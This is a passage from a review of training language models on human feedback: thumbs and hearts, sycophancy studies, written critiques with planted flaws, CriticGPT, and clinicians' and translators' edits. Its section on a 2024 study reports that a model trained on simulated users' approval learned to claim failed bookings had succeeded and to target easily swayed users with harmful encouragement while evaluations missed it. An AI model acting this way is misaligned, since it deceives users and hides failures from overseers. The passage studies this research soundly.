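Hearts carried some information. New users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, though satisfied people may simply do both. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also correlated very strongly (0.95) with the rate of hearts from real users. But users could give a heart either because a reply helped them or to say goodbye, and a reward model that predicts hearts well doesn't necessarily predict which replies help.

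### Simulated users who are easily swayed

Before the ChatGPT incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns to do when it is trained to win users' approval. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training. Other language models played its users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to make answers that users liked more likely and answers they disliked less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations. The conversations were about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions or politics.

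When the model could win every simulated user's approval by harmful means, it learned to do so within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Users did not have to be gullible for this to happen, because they could not see what had happened, like the annotators who watched the simulated robot hand.

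For personal problems, the researchers also made only some of the users easily swayed. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If $p$ is their share, the average reward is

$$R = p\,R_{\text{swayed}}(a_1) + (1-p)\,R_{\text{other}}(a_2),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the model's answers to the two groups. A model that can tell the groups apart can choose each answer separately, so a small $p$ leaves the best $a_1$ unchanged and only gives the model fewer examples to learn it from. The simulated users' background descriptions made this possible. If the model had to treat everyone alike, the other 98% would usually outweigh the few. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share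 on average.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after this training, much as OpenAI's offline evaluations failed to detect the problem with GPT-4o. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and tried to talk users out of their trips instead.

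The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it from real users. They also wrote the instructions that led simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that their set-up for risky decisions was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if users give such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

### Comparisons reward agreement too

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators who compare answers also sometimes favour flattery, which suggests that the thumbs format is not the only cause. The team took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching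 the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, since no feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

In another test, crowd workers compared two replies to a user with a false belief. One reply endorsed the belief, and the other corrected it and explained why. The workers had no stake in being right, since the mistaken user was someone else, and they could not look anything up. The researchers had deliberately made the false replies persuasive by using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. When they preferred the flattering reply, it was because they couldn't tell that it was wrong.

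Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, though the model was already sycophantic before that stage. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n selection, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question in three sets of comparisons, using an AI grader that separated justified from unjustified agreement. The gaps in the table show how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

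| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, because the user was often right. The gaps in the last column vary widely even though all three datasets use comparisons, so something besides the format must matter. The largest gap is in Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions. This fits the idea that people reward agreement more when they have a stake in it, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers. On contested moral claims, the gaps for Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were much closer,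 at 19.6 and 14.7 points.

*Who's in Charge?* allows a rough comparison between thumbs-up clicks and a developer's main reward model. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to confirm doubtful beliefs or take over decisions, then used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This selection barely changed the rate of problematic answers, whereas users' thumbs-ups had favoured conversations that contained them. The result partly fits OpenAI's explanation that its primary reward had been restraining sycophancy, but Anthropic's reward model was closer to neutral. Anthropic had also trained that model to reward honesty and harmlessness, so its difference from the thumbs-ups cannot be attributed to format. A better-controlled test would ask the same users to rate some answers by clicking and to compare others with each other.

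### Clicks as a secondary signal

Meta has described giving signals from users a limited role in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters in social conversations, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, because user signals remained "inherently noisy" even after extensive filtering. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. It used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and only to help select answers as training examples. The team still considers it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

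Relying on comparisons did not prevent over-optimisation at Meta. A reward model scored version 12 of its chatbot above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, but in a live trial a measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep that win rate below 65%. Meta's trial with users exposed a problem that the reward model had missed, whereas OpenAI's trial had hidden one. But because Meta was measuring engagement, a flattering chatbot that kept people talking could have passed.

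Users also complain in words, which give a developer more information than a thumbs-down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on such complaints improved results on MT-Bench but not on a harder test. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report more encouraging results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked models to revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. According to an AI judge, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

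The experiments tested revision rather than training. The judge's verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers had used an AI model to remove complaints that reflected only personal taste. When the judge instead compared the large model's two revisions directly, it chose the one made with the complaint only 34% of the time, even when it had found that only that revision fixed the problem.

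## Written critiques: people report only the faults they notice

An annotator who writes a critique without mentioning a particular sentence may have checked it and found it correct, or may have missed a mistake in it. The critique looks the same in both cases. Any method of training on critiques has to treat unmentioned sentences in some way, and the usual choice is to treat them as approved.

### Where an unnoticed fault goes

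One method uses the critique to produce a better answer and then trains the model to imitate it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*:

1. A model writes a summary.
2. An annotator describes its single most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revised summaries, using the critique.
4. The model estimates how likely each revision is to have followed the critique, and the developer keeps the one with the highest estimate.
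5. The developer trains a model on that revision as a demonstration.

If the annotator misses a fault at step 2, or thinks another one matters more, the critique leaves it out. Step 4 doesn't catch the omission, because it checks only whether the revision followed the critique. If the fault is still in the revision, step 5 trains the model to reproduce it.

Even the faults that annotators named often survived. The table shows how human evaluators judged the revisions.

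| Summary | Deals with the named fault | Preferred to the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without seeing the critique | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Revised with the critique, one version at random | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revised with the critique, version chosen in step 4 | 57.4% | 69.1% |

People who wrote a summary from scratch, without seeing the critique, avoided the named fault 74.0% of the time. The selection in step 4 was also weak. In a separate test, evaluators preferred the selected revision to a random one 56% of the time, but preferred the longest revision 65% of the time.

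A developer can also train a model to write critiques by using human critiques as demonstrations. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for video captions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. If a caption needed no correction, the model learned to respond with a fixed sentence saying the caption was accurate. So if everyone missed the faults in a caption, the model would be trained to call that caption accurate.

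The third method attaches error labels to passages. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark irrelevant or repetitive passages and false or unverifiable statements in answers to factual questions. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained an error. The researchers therefore labelled whole sentences for false or unverifiable statements, and parts of sentences for irrelevance or repetition. They labelled a segment "has error" if it overlapped a marked passage and "no error" otherwise. Reward models learned to predict these labels, and the answering model then received +1 for each segment predicted to be free of errors and −1 for every other segment.

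An unnoticed fault can earn the same reward as a correct statement. Suppose workers notice a certain kind of false claim 40% of the time, and the reward model can't predict which instances they will notice. It learns that each such claim has a 40% chance of being labelled an error, so it predicts "no error" and gives every one +1. If workers noticed 60% of them, it would give every one −1. The yes-or-no prediction acts as a majority vote, like the chess network's choice of move near temperature 0.

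Workers could not mark a passage for missing information, so they reported it for the whole answer. A third reward model learned from comparisons of how complete the answers were. Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when training ignores a category of error. Without the reward model for relevance, answers became 76% longer and copied much of the source text. Copied sentences are rarely false, so each probably earned another reward for accuracy.

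### Planted flaws in summaries

Researchers can measure how much people miss by planting faults and counting how many are reported. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked annotators to list every fault they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a long text. A model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others, and people wrote a third group that deliberately included a fault that was hard to detect. For each summary, one annotator worked alone, and another saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt or edit them.

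Annotators working alone reported the planted fault 27% of the time, and those with the model's critiques reported it 45% of the time. For model-written summaries, annotators found at least one fault in 54% of cases without the critiques and 78% with them, and the summaries' average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Annotators edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have accepted false ones. To check, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge the critiques. These writers considered 71% valid when annotators had help and 73% when annotators had none, so most of the increase was real. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor faults, usually omissions from the summary.

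Even with help, annotators missed more than half of the planted faults. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as necessary, so a full reading might have revealed more. The model also seemed able to recognise some answers as flawed without being able to explain what was wrong, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

### Inserted and natural bugs in code

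OpenAI repeated the exercise with computer programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI asked them to make each bug hard enough to find that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors also described each bug, and raters later used these descriptions to check whether a critique had mentioned the bug.

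A second set contained natural bugs, which are mistakes ChatGPT had made and an annotator had already reported. These are more realistic than inserted bugs but usually easier to find, because the set excludes every bug the annotator missed.

The human critics came from the contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still caught far fewer inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and less to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

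Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of inserted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to the paper's abstract. But OpenAI's summary of the research gives 63% as the result of comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT, so it is unclear which comparison the figure describes.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique instead of a blank page. The table summarises how the three kinds of critique compared.

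| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's critique | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, but seldom added their own. This probably explains why contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but didn't find more real ones.

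A critic that reports more problems will find more real bugs and invent more false ones. OpenAI controlled this by generating 28 critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ selects longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would require collecting data and training separately for each setting.

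They also used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critique may have influenced the reviewers. Still, they show that annotators sometimes missed serious faults in answers they rated "flawless".

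McAleese and colleagues did not train a new ChatGPT on the improved data. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but warn that a critic could also introduce its own consistent biases.

### What stronger critics still miss

The critic models of 2022 and 2024 are now well behind the best models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole project and run the code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to about 53% of its comments.

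OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer report fewer problems so that developers would trust it. If a comment has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of making it is

$$p \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

If catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. Nobody has to check the comments if the reviewer's output goes straight into training. If a false alarm there is as bad as losing one minute, the threshold falls below 2%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend separate systems for training and for human readers. They also warn that teams may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. People make the same mistake when they read silence in a human critique as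 approval.

Even strong critics overlook errors in research papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether models from the first half of 2026 and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so its misses were mostly systematic, but different models missed different errors.

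All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. Saunders and colleagues' model had been good at pointing out omissions, but it could compare the summary with the source text, whereas a reader of a research paper has to know what should be there.

Litvak did not measure how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers were false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83.2%) that another AI checker flagged in published AI papers, but the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings, found that some AI systems caught more critical flaws than human reviewers did, and that all the flaws reviewers invented were minor.

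AI critics may not yet be able to replace human ones. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people and AI reviewers mostly criticised different paragraphs of the same papers. AI critics can also share a bias. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and tended to favour specific detail and conventional methods, even when those contained the flaw.

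### How missing corrections affect a trained model

Cen and colleagues trained models on critiques of different quality, which OpenAI had not done. They recruited people with experience in film, motion design or games, selected about 3% of more than 600 applicants by examination, and trained them for a month. An expert critiqued each caption that a model had drafted, the model revised the caption, and the expert adjusted the critique until the caption was right. A second expert then checked the result.

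The researchers also used an AI model to damage the finished critiques in three ways. They trained the same kind of model on each version, then measured how closely the wording of each model's captions matched the experts' final captions and how often the model scored a corrected caption above the draft.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Prefers the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
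| After the second expert's check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Before the second expert's check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Damaged: names the fault but not the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Damaged: a necessary correction is missing | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Damaged: contains a false correction | 12.1 | 47.1% |

Removing a necessary correction brought the model's choice between captions close to guessing, at 50%. But the AI model removed the correction from every critique that contained one, and careful annotators would probably leave out fewer. The second row is better evidence about people because it contains mistakes that trained experts made. Those mistakes lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, although the table doesn't separate missed faults from false corrections.

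False corrections did the most damage, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that false alarms are acceptable in a checker used for training. This may be because training uses the critiques differently: a false alarm from OpenAI's checker lowers the score of a good program, while a false correction to a caption puts a false statement into the text that the model learns to write. In this experiment, the false statement usually replaced a correct one.

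### HelpSteer3: one group criticises and another edits

Cen and colleagues' experts kept working on each caption until it was right. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of critiques and edits, Wang and colleagues had some people write the critiques and others make the edits. They used more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Those who judged science or programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. Annotators could look up facts online but could not use language models.

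Annotators had to begin each critique by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and then explain why. For code, they were asked whether it had enough explanatory comments and followed good practice. For other languages, they had to report an answer in the wrong language. By directing attention to particular faults, these instructions probably make people more likely to report those faults than others.

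As in HelpSteer2-Preference, the team kept only the three critiques of each answer whose overall verdicts were closest. Early inspection had suggested that outliers were usually mistaken, for example when one person called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfect. But the one person may have noticed a fault that the other four missed. The rule then deletes the only report of that fault, and the answer never reaches an editor, because the team did not send editors answers that most people considered perfect.

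Editors then revised the remaining answers using the critiques. Nobody recorded which critiques an editor had followed, so the team had a Llama model compare them with the editor's summary of the changes. It removed critiques that the summary didn't address, leaving an average of 2.3 per edit. This keeps the model being trained from learning to ignore criticism, but a fault can also disappear from the data because an editor chose not to fix it. The team had the early poor edits redone to get good edits to pair with them.

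The model trained to imitate the good edits copied about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the critiques named clear faults. The token-by-token loss could cause this. Suppose editors depart from the draft at one word in 50, and the model can't predict where. At every point, the draft's next word then has a 98% chance of matching the editor's. A model that always writes the most probable word, as this one did, will copy the whole draft. Critiques make the changes more predictable, which may be why the model copied only some of the drafts.

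The further training on paired edits stopped the copying. The score on Arena Hard, where an AI judge grades answers to difficult user requests, rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

The team also trained an editing model without giving it critiques. It scored lower than the equivalent model with critiques on Arena Hard (84.5 against 86.4) but higher on the easier AlpacaEval (67.4 against 64.4). Critiques may matter most when an editor can't easily guess what is wrong, though the difference on Arena Hard is close to the margin of error.

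The model trained to write critiques often described an answer without suggesting any improvement, so the team had to generate 16 critiques to get about four that did. The human examples it was trained on may have encouraged this, since annotators had been asked to assess how helpful an answer was, and praise was a valid response.

### Whether a critique carries more information than a score

Unlike a score, a critique can give the reason for a verdict, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this helps. Workers agreed with one another more when marking specific errors than when comparing whole answers, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. The reward model for completeness predicted workers' judgements correctly 70.9% of the time, while one trained on overall comparisons was correct 57.2% of the time. Evaluators preferred the answers of the model trained on specific errors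 30.5% of the time and those of the model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, with ties in the rest.

But more informative feedback doesn't guarantee a better result. Scheurer and colleagues found that training on revised summaries did worse than training a reward model on comparisons and using it to choose the best of 64 summaries. The second method needs much more computation per summary, so the test does not isolate the effect of the format.

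How much a critique contains depends partly on the critic's skill, but a critic need not be better at the task than the writer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems criticised the answers of a model that solved 71.7%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75.0%. Noticing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. But McAleese and colleagues' contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge to recognise a bug.

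Critics also have to put the fault into words, and a manipulative tone may be harder to describe than a wrong date. OpenAI's testers noticed that something about the sycophantic GPT-4o felt off, but did not identify it as sycophancy. They could have recorded their unease in a rating without explaining it. The reasons people give can also be wrong, as when participants in the choice-blindness experiment justified choices they had never made.

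Finally, whoever interprets a critique may infer a different verdict from the one its writer reached. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI model read four reviewers' critiques of one paper submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The model may have misread the critiques, or the first two reviewers may have written more gently than they scored. HelpSteer3's required opening phrase reduces this risk because annotators must state their overall verdict before they explain it.

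## Edits: clinicians' changes to drafts and pushes on a robot arm

People who edit a draft can fix its faults without having to put them into words. The developer sees exactly what changed but not why. The editor may have corrected a mistake, followed a personal habit, or added something that nobody else knew.

Editing AI drafts is now routine in some jobs. Many clinicians use an ambient scribe, an AI system that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. The clinician corrects the draft before signing it. The developer gets these corrections from experts who need the note to be right, without having to pay annotators.

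### Facts that only the clinician knew

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined edits to 30,000 notes drafted by a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one medical change that the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may have seen a test result that the model never received, or remembered a conversation that nobody recorded. Such an edit can be correct, but a model trained to produce the edited note from the original input learns to make up plausible results, because it never saw the real ones.

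The 45% figure is rough. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher checked 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80% of them, which gives 45.6%. With so few checks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, and that range leaves out any notes the tagger missed.

The researchers split each edited note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes made for a single reason, and classified each in three ways.

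| Distinction | Question | Example of the first kind | Example of the second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Does the edit change the medical content? | Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded (clinical edits only) | Does the model's input support the change? | Adding a diagnosis from an earlier note | Adding a test result that only the clinician saw |
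| Global or personal | Would most clinicians make the edit? | Correcting a wrong diagnosis | Using a favourite abbreviation |

Real clinicians' edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated edits for their training experiments. They took 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records, and had three small open models draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content of the clinician's summary for that patient, and edited it again to match the clinician's style. Three nurse practitioners judged each of 25 sampled edits, and the majority found all 25 reasonable.

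GPT-5.5 edited these drafts in place of clinicians, but the facts it added came from clinicians' summaries. Its edits were heavy. They increased the average length of the drafts by Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three models, from 107 words to 305. A real editor would probably add less, because they would have to notice what was missing without a finished summary to copy from.

### Undoing the unsupported edits

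Jeong and colleagues trained each model to write the edited summaries from the patient's earlier notes. The models' summaries then matched clinicians' summaries better but became less accurate. On a 1-to-5 scale of how well a summary reflects the patient's records, Qwen's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94, Llama 3.1 8B's from 2.92 to 1.95, and Gemma 3 4B's from 2.32 to 2.14.

To fix this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare each atomic edit with the earlier notes and undo the edits it judged ungrounded. The table shows how Qwen's results changed as the researchers undid more of these edits. The match with clinicians' summaries is scored from 0 to 1 based on shared medical terms.

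| Training data | Match with clinicians' summaries | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 2.21 |
| 50% undone | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 2.72 |
| All undone | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Undoing the ungrounded edits restored almost all the lost accuracy and kept most of the improved match with the clinicians' summaries. The match was unlikely to fall much, because the researchers had removed unsupported details from the summaries used for this test, so a model gained nothing by guessing them. The accuracy result is more informative, and a small human check supports it. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and found that training on all the edits made the summary less faithful to the records in eight. When the ungrounded edits were undone before training, the summary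 was at least as faithful as the untrained model's in nine.

The filter may work less well on real edits. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged them, and when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians about whether an edit was grounded 75% to 80% of the time. It was much worse at separating global from personal edits, agreeing with nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25. For Qwen and Llama, undoing the personal edits as well made the output match clinicians' summaries less closely, so some of those edits were probably useful.

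When the researchers used the clinicians' own summaries as demonstrations, all three models also became less accurate on every measure. The problem arises in either format because the person knows more than the model. An edit at least shows which statements the person added to the draft, so the developer has fewer to check.

### Target, preference or cost

Jeong and colleagues used the edited text as a demonstration, or target. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares this with treating the edit as a preference for the edited text over the draft, and with treating it as a cost, where the number of changes measures how bad the draft was and the model learns to write drafts that need fewer changes.

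If the developer treats the edit as a target, every fault that the editor leaves in place becomes part of the right answer. Misra and colleagues describe this mathematically. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability, over all possible drafts, that the editor turns a draft into the ideal answer in one go. Then

$$\text{distance}(\text{edited texts},\ \text{ideal}) \le (1-\gamma)\times \text{distance}(\text{drafts},\ \text{ideal}),$$

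where the distance measures how differently two sources spread their probability over possible answers. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, up to 70% of the original gap can remain after editing. More data won't close it, because the model is learning to write what editors leave behind. HelpSteer3's editing model, which often returned the draft unchanged, was an extreme case.

Treating the edit as a preference largely avoids this problem, since a fault in both versions roughly cancels out. Misra and colleagues prove that the remaining error can shrink towards zero with enough data, under certain assumptions. One is that the better an answer $y'$ is than $y$, the more likely people are to change $y$ into $y'$ rather than the reverse. Another is that the drafts and edits in the data cover the kinds of answer the trained model might give.

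The first assumption fails when editors share a bias. HelpSteer3's early editors tended to shorten answers, and a model trained on those preferences would learn that shorter is better. Ungrounded additions don't cancel out either. A test result that only the clinician knew appears in the edited note but not in the draft, so training on the comparison rewards the model for adding it.

Treating the edit as a penalty has a different weakness, because it counts words without regard to their importance. Suppose a draft leaves out a blood test, and the clinician adds the six words "Potassium was 4.1 on repeat testing." If the draft had invented the same sentence with a value of 3.8, the clinician would have changed only one word, or none if they had missed the error. A model trained to minimise edits could therefore learn to guess test results rather than leave them out.

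Word counts can be a poor guide to quality more generally. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of translators correcting machine translations from English into six languages, found that editing effort correlated poorly with automatic measures of translation quality. Those measures are also flawed, so we can't tell from this result which of the two is the poor guide to quality.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two interpretations but not the third, because the version of it they had analysed was hard to implement. Language models played all the users. Each had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting, and edited drafts by Llama 3.1 8B to fit them. Thorough editors applied all their preferences, while partial editors applied only some each time. The researchers trained models on each kind of edit, then measured how much a thorough editor changed the trained models' drafts.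 The table gives the number of changes divided by draft length, so lower is better.

| How the model learned from edits | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| As targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| As preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| As both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

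As the theory predicts, training on targets worked better when the editors were thorough. When they edited only partially, it hardly improved the summaries. Partial editing did less harm to training on preferences, but in one case that training produced worse summaries than no training. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before testing. Training on both gave by far the best summaries, but for emails it did worse than training on preferences alone.

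Misra and colleagues also let the system try several of the trained models on new requests and favour those whose drafts needed the fewest changes. This method never performed best, but it was the least likely to fall far behind the method that did. Since the number of changes was also the measure of success, the experiment could not detect faults that the simulated users overlooked.

### How closely edited translations follow the draft

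Real editors may make only partial corrections because they anchor on the draft. To measure this, researchers need to know what people would have written without a draft. Some machine translation datasets allow this comparison because they contain both an edited machine translation and a fresh human translation of the same text.

*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared edited machine translations with fresh translations in three datasets. One measure was variety of vocabulary, calculated as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Another was how closely the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech resembled that of the target language rather than the source language. The table shows how far machine translations and edited translations fell below fresh ones on each measure.

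| Texts | Vocabulary, machine | Vocabulary, edited | Word order, machine | Word order, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, English to German | −10.9% | −3.9% | −18.7% | −6.3% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −6.0% | −1.2% | −11.1% | −2.0% |
| News, German to English | −2.9% | −2.1% | −33.7% | −13.8% |
| News, English to German | −3.6% | −1.8% | −32.3% | −11.3% |
| News, Spanish to German | −5.9% | −1.3% | −20.7% | −8.6% |

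The edited translations fall between the machine translations and the fresh ones in every row. Editors closed 30% to 82% of that gap, depending on language and measure. Sentence lengths in the edited news translations also stayed closer to the source text's than those in the fresh translations did.

This closeness is partly due to the instructions. The translators in these two datasets edited lightly, and those working on the news texts were told to make only the changes needed for an acceptable translation. But in a third dataset, of Chinese news translated into English, translators edited fully and their vocabulary was still 4.8% less varied than in translations written from scratch.

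The fresh translations are also imperfect points of comparison, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The fresh news translations in the table were made from Czech originals rather than from the languages listed. Volunteers may have produced the fresh subtitle translations, while professionals did the editing.

Comparing different machine drafts of the same text avoids these problems. For the English-to-German subtitles, older statistical systems kept much closer to English word order than neural ones did. On word order, the statistical drafts scored 31.4% below fresh translations and the neural drafts scored 5.9% below. Editing narrowed these gaps to 9.1% and 3.4%. The neural systems, however, used less varied vocabulary, scoring 12.2% below fresh translations before editing and 4.2% below after it, compared with 9.6% and 3.5% for the statistical systems. The edited texts kept the particular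 weaknesses of the system that had drafted them, which is good evidence that the drafts influenced the editors.

Staying close to a draft does not necessarily make a translation worse. Toral reviews studies in which edited translations had about as many mistakes as fresh ones, or fewer. Readers preferred the fresh translations in some of those studies and the edited ones in others. In one study, neither translation students nor a computer program could reliably tell the two apart.

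A tendency too faint to notice in one text can still affect training if it appears throughout the dataset. If a developer uses edited drafts as targets, the new model partly learns to write like the model that wrote the drafts. Treating the edits as preferences should weaken this effect.

### People editing language-model drafts

The translation systems in those datasets date from 2018 or earlier, and today's language models write much more fluently. Better drafts need fewer corrections, but their fluency may also discourage people from making useful changes.

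In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people edit abstracts of research papers. People with relevant expertise prepared an abstract for an imaginary conference, with payments to encourage good work. Some started with an abstract written by the paper's human authors and others with one generated by AI. Within each group, only some knew where their abstract came from. Other experts then decided whether to accept the edited versions.

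People who did not know the source made fewer changes to the AI-generated abstracts, which they tended to find more readable. When people knew the source, the difference in changes largely disappeared, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts. Reviewers accepted abstracts from both sources at similar rates.

The number of changes therefore depended partly on how readable the draft seemed and what people believed about its author. A developer who took fewer edits to mean a better draft would have concluded that the AI abstracts were better, although the reviewers did not prefer them. The experiment did not measure anchoring directly, because nobody wrote an abstract from scratch for comparison.

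How people edit a text may depend more on the text itself than on whether AI or a person wrote it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed records of people editing AI and human abstracts, using five measures of language. An abstract's score before editing explained 8.5% of the variation in how much that score changed. Whether AI or a person had written it explained only 0.4%, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Abstracts with low scores improved the most, which suggests people were responding to real weaknesses, though very low scores also tend to rise by chance when a text changes.

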